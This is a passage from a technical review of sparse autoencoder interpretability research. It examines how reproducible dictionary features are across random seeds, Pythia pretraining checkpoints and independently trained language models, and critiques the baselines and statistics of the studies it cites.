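A feature can fail to reappear even when the new dictionary represents the same information. Suppose that part of a model's activity lies in a plane and points in every direction equally often. Dictionary A has three features, at 0°, 120° and 240°. Every point in the plane lies on one of these directions or between two of them, so a positive combination of at most two features rebuilds it exactly. Dictionary B has its features at 60°, 180° and 300°, and works just as well, although it shares no features with A.

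A TopK SAE with k = 2 has zero error here with either dictionary, so its random initialization determines which one it learns. Each feature in A is 60° from the nearest feature in B, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature has a match at 0.7. Both dictionaries still span the same plane, and every feature in A is an exact linear combination of features in B, so changing the seed changes the axes but not the subspace.

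Suppose instead that the activations only point at 0°, 120° or 240°. Dictionary A now seems clearly better, since it needs one feature where B needs two. But TopK still doesn't favor A, because both dictionaries have zero error within the limit of two features. An L1 penalty would favor A, because an activation of length one at 0° has a total strength of 1 in A and 2 in B.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of GPT-2 behave somewhat like this as a group. They computed the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features and found that these captured nearly as much of another dictionary's unstable features as that dictionary's own main directions did. This is weaker evidence than agreement on a plane would be, because the unstable features effectively fill 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and a subspace that large would already contain around 60% of a random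 direction's squared length.

A synthetic test shows that this mechanism can make true features unstable across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues invented 100 true features in 32 dimensions, placed 20 of them in a single plane, and generated activations by adding up eight features at a time. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although all 20 were used in the data. Failure to reappear is thus poor evidence that a feature doesn't exist. But the researchers note that the test doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

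The example also falls outside a theorem that Song and colleagues use to explain why TopK SAEs can be consistent. Under the theorem's conditions, a dictionary is unique apart from the order and scaling of its features. One condition is that no two codes with at most $k$ active features produce the same activation. Three features in a plane break this condition when $k$ is at least 2, because different combinations of one or two of them can produce the same activation. The theorem also requires varied enough data and perfect reconstruction, and SAEs trained on language models don't reconstruct perfectly.

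### Width, sparsity and SAE design

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries agreed less on Pythia-160M. The later results of Gerasimov and colleagues are less uniform. In some layers more features made the dictionary more stable, and in others less:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features: stable / unstable | 65,536 features: stable / unstable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% / 22% | 39% / 9% |
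| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% / 3% | 43% / 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% / 14% | 63% / 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% / 6% | 32% / 47% |

Synthetic data suggest why there is no simple rule. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones, it matched the true features well (0.95), but two such SAEs agreed less with each other (0.77). With spare capacity, each run can learn a different set of good approximations. Agreement fell to 0.60 when 80 features represented 800 true ones. A dictionary can therefore be too wide or too narrow, and nobody knows the right width for a real layer.

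Agreement changes more regularly with sparsity, falling as more features are allowed to fire at once. In GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% as $k$ rose from 32 to 80, while the variance explained rose from 86% to 90%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a much steeper drop on Pythia-70M with 8,192 features, from 64% at $k = 64$ to 56% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$. Most features in the $k = 256$ dictionary had stopped firing, but even among those still firing, only about 16% were stable.

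SAEs with an L1 penalty usually agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found 81% of features stable and 0.3% unstable for a ReLU SAE about as sparse as their main TopK design. The ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, however, at 83% compared with 89% for TopK. The difference in agreement fits the plane example, where an L1 penalty can break a tie that TopK does not.

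Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK dictionaries were more consistent across seeds than standard ReLU ones. Their ReLU dictionaries contained many features that almost never fired, which lowered the average consistency. That may explain part of the disagreement, but the researchers also chose their settings differently.

### Training tokens

More training makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike, but it is unlikely to remove the dependence on the seed completely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. With more tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features kept growing slowly.

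As in Liu's small arithmetic model, SAEs can look finished long before their features have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on small amounts of activation data from Gemma-2-2B and matched each one to an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Their BatchTopK design limits the number of active features across a batch, so some tokens can use more than others. These were the shares of features that passed the strict rule:

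| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to that of the full SAE. Even at 5 million, 67% of BatchTopK features had the same partner under both the encoder and the decoder, but the directions were still too far apart to count as matches.

These figures aren't same-model baselines, because the two SAEs in each comparison were trained on different amounts of data. They may also be too high, because the two runs may have started from the same random weights, and independent seeds would probably agree less. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs from the ReLU dictionaries, and in two of them the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that is very unlikely unless the runs shared their starting weights.

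### Crowding by neighbouring features

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* found that features in crowded parts of a dictionary tend to be more stable across seeds. It measures crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. The paper started from the opposite intuition, which the plane example might also suggest, that crowded features should be less stable because a new run could arrange a tight cluster in many ways.

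Two checks suggest that crowded features don't match across seeds merely because they have more candidates nearby. When the researchers randomly rotated the second dictionary, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence, crowding no longer predicted matches. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had correlations of 0.03 or less.

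This can still be consistent with unstable features sharing a subspace, because a group of features can occupy few dimensions without being crowded by this measure. For example, three features spaced 120° apart in a plane span only two dimensions, but none has a close neighbour.

Firing frequency is a less reliable predictor of a feature's stability. Song and colleagues found that average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. But those two groups contain only 160 of some 16,000 features, and the averages for the large middle groups ranged from 0.74 to 0.89. In the Pythia-70M experiments, ranking features by frequency alone put a stable feature above an unstable one only 61% of the time, and in GPT-2 it did no better than chance.

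A researcher can estimate stability from a single SAE. Using six statistics from one run, including crowding, frequency and average strength, a classifier ranked 87% of pairs correctly. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M did almost as well on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. It did much worse across training budgets. When fitted on SAEs trained for 50 million tokens, it ranked only 70% of pairs correctly on SAEs trained for a billion.

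### Very large activations

The dictionary-wide match rate can be a poor guide to how often the features researchers care about most will match. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models showed similar gaps.

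Language models often produce a few enormous activation values, mostly at particular token positions. These values can make a single direction $v$ account for nearly all the variance in a layer (97% in GPT-2's middle layer). An SAE could represent this direction with one feature along $v$, but it could also use two features along $v + u$ and $v - u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. When both fire equally, the $u$ parts cancel. Any perpendicular $u$ works, so SAEs trained with different seeds learn different ones and their features don't match.

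The cancellation also makes these features look important, because removing one of the pair leaves the other's $u$ part to disturb the model. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature perpendicular to $v$, which left the reconstruction of $v$ intact. This alone reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

Their remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the match rate of the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The rate for the whole dictionary usually changed by only a few points, for example from 47% to 44% in GPT-2, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it rose from 48% to 61%. For an SAE that is already trained, excluding features partly aligned with $v$ from the ranking works almost as well.

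This seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features have little effect. But the features that split the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so a random sample of unstable features contains few of them. Delisle and Tan also found that, across whole dictionaries, more important features recur slightly more often. The exception is at the very top of the ranking, where researchers tend to look.

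### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedies add a penalty to the training loss. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty on feature strengths to a TopK SAE on GPT-2. The match rate rose from 6% to 95% for the top 50 features and from 46% to 57% for the whole dictionary, with almost no loss in reconstruction. A much stronger penalty on Pythia-1.4B raised the match rate for the whole dictionary from 63% to 93%, but only about eight features fired per token instead of 64, and the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction rose from 23% to 54%.

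Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalised large weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the strictly matched share of live features from under 2% to about 35%, but roughly 90% of features died. At $k = 40$, the penalty cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of matched features grew from at most about 330 to about 600, a far smaller increase than in the matched share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from the smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare their SAE with an ordinary one of that size.

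Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAEs without changing the dictionary's width. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary on 2 million tokens. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. It scored slightly better on two interpretability benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one. Some of the selected features also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction a little.

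*Beyond SAEs* proposes a more thorough change called ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a small optimisation problem, solved for every activation, to find the best sparse combination of features. Across two vision and two language models, its average matched cosine was 0.84, which was 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. For agreement in feature strengths, its lead over the best design was 13.3%. Solving each problem separately makes training slower, and the experiments cover only small models.

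### What a baseline must hold fixed

A researcher can't simply borrow a baseline from another study of the same model. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* and Jedryszek and Crook both trained TopK SAEs at layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The first study reports that 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, while in the second, fewer than 10% of features trained without the weight penalty had a decoder cosine above 0.7. Both figures use the same decoder cosine cutoff, so the strictness of the matching rule can't explain the gap. It evidently comes from differences in the dictionaries' width and training.

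The baseline SAEs should therefore come from the same layer as the SAEs in the comparison they support, and have the same design, width, sparsity, training data and number of tokens. In GPT-2, the stable share rises from 34% at layer 4 to 48% at layer 10 with nothing else changed, so an average over layers would be too high for layer 4 and too low for layer 10.

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and the Pythia-70M experiments all used the same data in the same order for every SAE, which probably makes dictionaries easier to match. If the SAEs in the baseline share a data order but those compared across models or checkpoints don't, some of the difference in match rates will come from the difference in data order. The starting weights should be independent in both cases, since shared starting weights can also make dictionaries agree.

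The baseline must also cover the same kind of features and use the same matching rule. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Delisle and Tan, the match rate is 47% for all live features but under 6% for the 50 most important. If 20% of the most important features recurred in a second model, this would look like a failure to reproduce when compared with the 47% rate, but like surprisingly good agreement when compared with the rate for the top 50. Dead features need equal care, because a dictionary in which most features never fire can have a low match rate for reasons unrelated to the model.

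## Measuring persistence across pretraining checkpoints

To measure persistence, researchers have to decide which feature at a later checkpoint, if any, is the same as a given feature at an earlier one. They can train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features, start each SAE from the previous SAE's weights, or train a single crosscoder on all the checkpoints. Separate SAEs tend to make features look shorter-lived than they are, while inherited weights and crosscoders tend to make them look longer-lived.

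### Separate SAEs

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) and four layers of each model. They ran all the SAEs on the same 20,000 tokens, correlated the features' activity between each checkpoint and the next, and paired features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm. A pair counts as a match if its correlation is at least 0.5. A feature with no match at the previous checkpoint counts as a birth, one with no match at the next counts as a death, and an unbroken chain of matches is a lineage.

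This procedure adds false births and deaths. If the model still has a feature but the new SAE doesn't recover it, the researcher records a death, then a birth if a later SAE recovers it. These errors accumulate over successive checkpoints. Suppose the model doesn't change and each new SAE recovers 75% of the previous one's features, about the average that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. If every feature had the same 75% chance, only 24% would survive five transitions. If half the features always recurred and the other half had a 50% chance at each transition, the average would still be 75% at the first transition, but 52% would survive all five, nearly all of them from the reliable half. Features that SAE training recovers reliably are therefore overrepresented in long lineages, even when the model isn't changing.

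An SAE can also fail at a particular checkpoint. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. The layer's activations had collapsed into a few dimensions. By the end of training, replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction hurt the model more than replacing them with their average. Stecher and colleagues treat this as a real reorganisation of the layer, and training the SAE on ten times as many tokens barely changed the number of active features (38 instead of 37). But an SAE that reconstructs the layer this badly is poor evidence about which features the model still has, so the drop in active features shouldn't be taken to mean that the model lost hundreds of features.

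### SAEs that inherit their weights

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced SAE-Track, which takes less compute, in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. For Pythia-410M, for example, they trained the first SAE on the untrained model with 300 million tokens. They then started each later SAE from the previous one's weights and trained it on 5 or 15 million more. This removes the need to match features between checkpoints, because each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so feature 100 at one checkpoint is feature 100 at the next.

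Their justification is that activations change gradually. They prove that one step of gradient descent moves an activation by at most about $\eta L G$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G$ bounds the size of the gradient and $L$ bounds how strongly activations respond to the weights. However, most of Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the bound between neighbouring checkpoints is 1,000 times looser. Xu and colleagues list widely spaced checkpoints among the reasons tracking can fail.

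The plane example from the previous section, in which two different sets of three features work equally well, shows how inheritance favours continuity. SAEs trained separately at each checkpoint could learn either set, so features would seem to appear and disappear even though the plane never changed. An SAE that inherits one set already has zero error, so training would leave it unchanged. The same three features would then seem to last for the whole run, but neither this persistence nor the turnover between separate SAEs would be evidence about the model.

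A feature can also keep its position while changing its meaning. One feature in SAE-Track first fired on both senses of the word "firm", but by the end of training it fired only when the word meant a company. Xu and colleagues therefore read the top examples for 256 sampled features at successive checkpoints. Some features kept their meaning, some changed meaning, and some went from noisy activity to a coherent pattern.

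To check that the trends weren't produced by the direction of tracking, they also ran the method backwards from the final checkpoint, and the results looked similar. This is good evidence against the worry that early features fill the dictionary and leave no room for later ones. It doesn't remove the bias towards continuity, because SAEs in the backward run inherit weights too. They also compared the tracked SAE at the final checkpoint with one trained from scratch. The two had similar reconstruction and sparsity, but this doesn't test whether they contained the same features.

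One of their measures depends much less on inheritance. For each feature, they took the tokens that activate it most strongly at the final checkpoint (typically 25) and asked how similar the model's activations on those tokens were at earlier checkpoints:

$$M_i(t) = \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{top tokens of feature } i \text{ at } t) - \overline{\mathrm{sim}}(\text{random tokens}).$$

This version does not use the SAEs from intermediate checkpoints. Features for single tokens, such as "century", scored highly from the start, while the scores of features for broader concepts rose gradually. The measure starts from the features present at the end of training, so it can show when those features formed but not whether others disappeared.

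Xu and colleagues also found that feature directions keep changing after the features' meanings have settled. Inherited weights should make directions look more stable than they are, so this finding is more convincing than a finding of stability would be.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids matching in a different way. For each token, it takes the activations $x_t$ from every checkpoint $t$ and computes a single set of feature strengths from all of them. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with that checkpoint's own directions:

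$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)} x_t + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_t = b^{(t)} + \sum_i z_i\, w_i^{(t)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar function that sets low scores to zero. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on pretraining checkpoints with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(z_i \lVert w_i^{(t)} \rVert\big),$$

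where $\Omega$ roughly counts the active features. If a feature is absent at checkpoint $t$, a long direction $w_i^{(t)}$ would add error and increase the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The length $\lVert w_i^{(t)} \rVert$, called the decoder norm, therefore serves as a measure of how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

To test this measure, Ge and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict, from one checkpoint's activations, whether a feature was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norms, so features with larger norms tended to be easier to predict. The labels came from the crosscoder's shared activation strengths, so the test shows that the norm tracks how well a checkpoint encodes the crosscoder's own feature. A separate SAE trained on that checkpoint might not find the feature.

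Because a feature's strengths are shared across checkpoints, the crosscoder assumes continuity. The feature's direction can change between checkpoints, but its firing pattern is nearly fixed. In this design, the pattern can change only through a gate that can switch the feature off at checkpoints where its direction vector is short. A crosscoder can therefore show that a feature weakened or rotated, but not that it gradually came to fire on different tokens.

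Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder won't merge unrelated features, because each would add noise whenever the other was active, and will rarely split one feature into two, because that wastes space in the dictionary. Both arguments seem right, but the second also explains the bias. Suppose a feature changes slightly at step 10,000. Using one entry before the change and another after it would not increase the sparsity penalty, which is summed over checkpoints, but it would use two dictionary entries. A crosscoder short of space may therefore put related but distinct features in a single entry, making them look like one long-lived feature.

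### Emergence and rotation near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders across 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B, with 800 million tokens each. Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present at initialization, dropped and recovered suddenly around step 128, and then slowly decayed. The others, which they call emergent, mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points.

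Most emergent features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints, where a feature counts as present if its decoder norm is above 0.3. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come before step 10,000, and 11 of those come before step 1,000, so a feature that forms late can't reach 60% even if it never disappears. For example, a feature that first appears at step 9,000 and lasts to the end is present at only 41% of checkpoints. A feature that emerges at step 1,000 and lasts to the end is present at 66%, and it has to last until at least step 130,000 to exceed 60%. This suggests that most of these features formed early and lasted for nearly the whole run, although the crosscoder's bias towards continuity may have lengthened some of the measured lifetimes.

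Around step 1,000, most features turned sharply to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They then rotated more slowly, so their final directions still resembled those from just after the turn. The crosscoders started training with identical directions for every checkpoint, so if anything the method should have understated this rotation. The reported average doesn't show whether the whole space rotated together or each feature moved separately.

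Work on a different part of the model supports the timing. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on the weights of the unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. In Pythia, the unembedding changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. Twenty of their 21 Pythia dictionaries showed the largest change in that window, and the other showed it in an adjacent window.

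Later features tend to be more complex. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 emergent features for complexity, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features peaked. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

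### Features present at initialization

A network can have features before it has learned anything, because random weights still give different tokens different activations, and an SAE can use those differences to detect particular tokens. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that single-token features exist from the start. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M were present at initialization.

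Stecher and colleagues report that about a third of their long-lived features were already weakly active at step 0 (31% in Pythia-410M and 35% to 40% in Pythia-160M, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses). Persistence from step 0 is therefore weak evidence that a feature was learned, since such a feature may come from the text and its tokenization.

Checkpoints near initialization also greatly affect how many features seem to disappear. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. A persistence rate therefore means little unless the researcher says which checkpoint the count starts from. In the same study, the shares also varied with the dictionary's width and sparsity.

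### A feature can remain present but stop mattering

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured how much each feature contributes to a task at different checkpoints. They first looked for checkpoints where accuracy or the model's activations changed sharply, then trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. For Pythia-1B, the triplet consisted of checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000. They did the same for OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B.

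The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have" after a subject. A feature's indirect effect at checkpoint $t$, $\mathrm{IE}_t$, is the change in $\log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$ when its strength is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimated this from gradients, which is much cheaper than removing every feature in turn. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

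$$\mathrm{RelIE}_t = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_t|}{\sum_{t'} |\mathrm{IE}_{t'}|}.$$

For example, a feature that detects prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at the three checkpoints, so it mattered for agreement only at the last one. A feature for "man" scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it mattered at the first checkpoint, barely at the second, and again at the third.

To check the score, they removed the ten most important features for each type of agreement one at a time and compared the actual effects between checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, these effects had average rank correlations of 0.95 with relative indirect effect and 0.79 with relative decoder norm. The test somewhat favours relative indirect effect, because they chose the features by their estimated effects. The lowest correlation for decoder norm was 0.32, in one comparison between the earliest two checkpoints. Decoder norm is therefore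 a reasonable guide to whether a feature is present, but less reliable for judging whether the model uses it.

Accuracy on the task had levelled off by 4 billion tokens, but the features the model used for it kept changing. Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, while others mattered at only one. Ge and colleagues saw something similar in sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", where three features were each the main contributor at different points in training. This is compatible with their finding that most features last, because a feature can stay in the model after another replaces it as the main contributor.

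Bayazit and colleagues trained every crosscoder with three seeds, but report only averages across seeds for the number of active features, the number of dead features and reconstruction quality. In the Pythia triplet, using reconstructed activations raised the model's loss by an average of 0.03 at the earliest checkpoint and 0.54 at the last. The results therefore show that training produces crosscoders of similar quality across seeds, but not whether it produces the same features.

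The hand-written feature labels offer a little informal evidence that some features recur. Three Pythia crosscoders were trained on different sets of checkpoints, all of which included the one at 1 billion tokens. Each crosscoder had a feature for words ending in "-ists", one for words ending in "-ans" and one for "woman". These are only a few of the most important features, and nobody measured how well they match.

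### About fifty long-lived features

Stecher and colleagues make the most ambitious claims about persistence. They identify 51 "persistent carriers" in Pythia-160M and 49 in Pythia-410M. These are features whose lineages are stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0. They argue that these features form a "scaffold" that is largely fixed in the first 1% of training, and that later features organise around it.

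There must be more than fifty persistent features, however. The paper also reports that 43% of the features with the broadest firing patterns at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M survived to the end. This broadest group was a quarter of the 3,198 active features, so about 340 lasted through all six checkpoints. The 51 carriers must have met further conditions. An appendix mentions two. The feature must be broad enough to contain the firing patterns of at least ten others, and its direction must sharpen steadily.

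The SAEs had very little training. The stated batch size and number of steps come to 256,000 tokens per SAE, but an appendix gives 128,000. Ghosh and colleagues found that only 2% of BatchTopK features passed the strict matching rule after 5 million tokens. They used a different model and a stricter rule, but their result suggests that these dictionaries would vary a lot between seeds. The study also ignores features that fire on less than 0.5% of tokens. With 32 of 49,152 features active per token, the average feature in Pythia-160M fires on only 0.065% of tokens, so the results cover only a minority of features that fire unusually often.

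The definitions partly guarantee that carriers appear early. By step 1,000, 73% of carriers in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M were present, but any lineage that covers four of the six checkpoints has to begin by step 40,000. The paper cites as support for its conclusion that the share present by step 1,000 rises to 100% when carriers must appear at all six checkpoints. That result is guaranteed, because step 1,000 is one of the six.

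The paper also reports that features emerge, die and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Unequal gaps between checkpoints could produce much of this difference. Suppose each comparison between two SAEs gave the same number of false births. The first 1,000 steps contain one comparison and the next 142,000 contain five, so the rate of false births per step would fall 28-fold even if the model never changed.

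Some of the early turnover in the raw counts appears to be real. Weighted by the number of tokens on which the new features fire, births in Pythia-160M fell from 1.29 million between steps 0 and 1,000 to 154,000 between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Each figure comes from a single comparison, so a constant number of false births per comparison can't explain the eightfold drop.

### What removing the long-lived features costs

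To test whether the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed them all at once from the four layers and measured the increase in the model's loss. They compared this with the increase from removing each of two other groups of about the same size. "Non-persistent roots" are as broad as the carriers by the containment measure but have shorter lineages. "Matched leaves" contain no other feature's firing pattern, but come from the same layers as the carriers and fire about as often. The table gives the increases in nats, with 95% intervals. An increase of 0.69 nats halves the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

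| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Matched leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In Pythia-160M, the intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap widely. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, especially if all groups were tested on the same text, but the paper gives no interval for the difference itself. The paper reports that carriers have 91 times the effect of leaves, but that ratio isn't meaningful because the leaves' effect is slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

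The difference between carriers and non-persistent roots is much clearer in Pythia-410M, but removing the leaves there degraded the model more than removing the non-persistent roots, and the intervals don't overlap. The leaves were supposed to provide a baseline near zero, but did so in only one of the two models. The carriers' effect in Pythia-410M is about twice that of the leaves.

Even the clear result may have little to do with a feature's history. If non-persistent roots are features that SAE training recovers less reliably, removing them should do less damage whether or not they formed late. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features did less damage in GPT-2.

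The damage in Pythia-160M also came from an unexpected subset, the 19 carriers that a language model could label only with low confidence. Many of them respond to broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55). Removing the other 32, which respond to things like discourse markers and word endings, raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17). Stecher and colleagues argue that the scaffold result survives without the first group, but removing the other 32 carriers had no detectable effect on the loss.

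Very large activations may be part of the reason. In each layer of Pythia-160M that contains carriers, the largest activation value is at least eight times the average length of the activation vector. Delisle and Tan showed that such values can make features look far more important than they are, so the test is worth repeating with the dominant direction subtracted.

In another test, Stecher and colleagues replaced each carrier's final direction with its direction from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the carriers did. They conclude that most of the carriers' importance comes from how their directions changed after that step. A simpler explanation is that the model's coordinates had moved, as Ge and colleagues' rotation suggests, so the old directions were adding the wrong vectors.

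### Predicting which features last

Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict, from firing patterns at step 1,000, which features would turn out to be carriers. Their classifier ranked a future carrier above another feature 80% of the time in Pythia-160M and 83% in Pythia-410M. But only 37 of the 3,198 features in Pythia-160M were future carriers. The 37 features that the classifier rated most likely included only four of them, about nine times as many as expected by chance.

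The strongest predictors were how broadly a feature fires and how many other features' firing patterns it contains. If carriers also have to be broad at the end of training, as the appendix suggests, the classifier is partly predicting later breadth from earlier breadth. It may also be predicting which features an SAE recovers reliably. The classifier in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* scored 87% on that task using similar statistics, with no model training between the dictionaries. A comparable score here therefore doesn't show that we can tell at step 1,000 what later training will do to a feature.

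### What the replications leave out

Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more seeds for Pythia-160M and two more for Pythia-410M. The number of carriers varied by at most 12%, and at least 70% of carriers were broad features that appeared early. In every Pythia-410M replication, removing carriers harmed the model more than removing non-persistent roots. Stecher and colleagues don't report whether the same was true in Pythia-160M, where the original difference was uncertain.

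The paper describes the replications only as "independent initialisations", which could mean new model seeds (a test of cross-model reproduction) or only new dictionary seeds. Either way, it reports similar carrier counts but doesn't report whether the same features became carriers, so two runs could each have 51 carriers with none in common.

The paper also doesn't report a same-model baseline. A useful control would be to train six SAEs on the final checkpoint with different dictionary seeds, then chain their features together as if they came from six points in training. Every birth and death in that sequence would be false. If the sequence also produced about fifty carriers whose removal hurt the model's performance, the original carriers' long lineages would reflect SAE training rather than the model's development.

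## Measuring reproduction across independently trained models

Testing whether features reappear in another model is simpler than tracking them through training, because errors can't build up from checkpoint to checkpoint. The researcher runs both models on the same tokens, trains a dictionary on each model's activations, and pairs each feature with the feature in the other dictionary whose activity correlates most with its own. The researcher can compare decoder directions only after aligning the two models' coordinates.

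The result should then be compared with the chance level and the same-model baseline. The baseline is hard to guess because it varies so much between studies. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second dictionary of the same size when the dictionaries had 512 features, 87.0% when they had 4,096 and 54.5% when they had 32,768. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counts a match only if each feature is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, and it reports baselines of 2.7% for Gemma 3 and 2.3% for Llama. The strict rule probably isn't the only reason these are so low, since Paulo and Belrose found 30% with a strict rule of their own. When the baseline is below 3%, a low match rate between two different models would be uninformative.

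The strength of the evidence also depends on what else differs between the models. Models of one architecture trained from different seeds normally share a training corpus, a tokenizer and a width, while models from different developers often differ in all three. Poor matching between Llama and Qwen is therefore weak evidence that features depend on the seed, but if their features did match well, that would be stronger evidence for natural features than a good match between two seeds.

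### Neurons in five GPT-2 models

Researchers matched neurons this way before they matched SAE features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds, correlating every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four over 100 million tokens.

For a baseline, they replaced the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons. This keeps the layer's information but destroys the individual neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is its best correlation with a real neuron minus its best correlation with a mixture, averaged over the four other models:

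$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big).$$

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

The threshold is so strict that a neuron with a best correlation of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.25 would miss it, so we can't compare these percentages directly with SAE match rates. The researchers say there is no principled cutoff.

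The neurons that did qualify seem to recur reliably. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.105 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one, so most had good counterparts in all four models. They tended to fire rarely but strongly, and most had clear interpretations. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, one to the token after a comma, and another to medical text.

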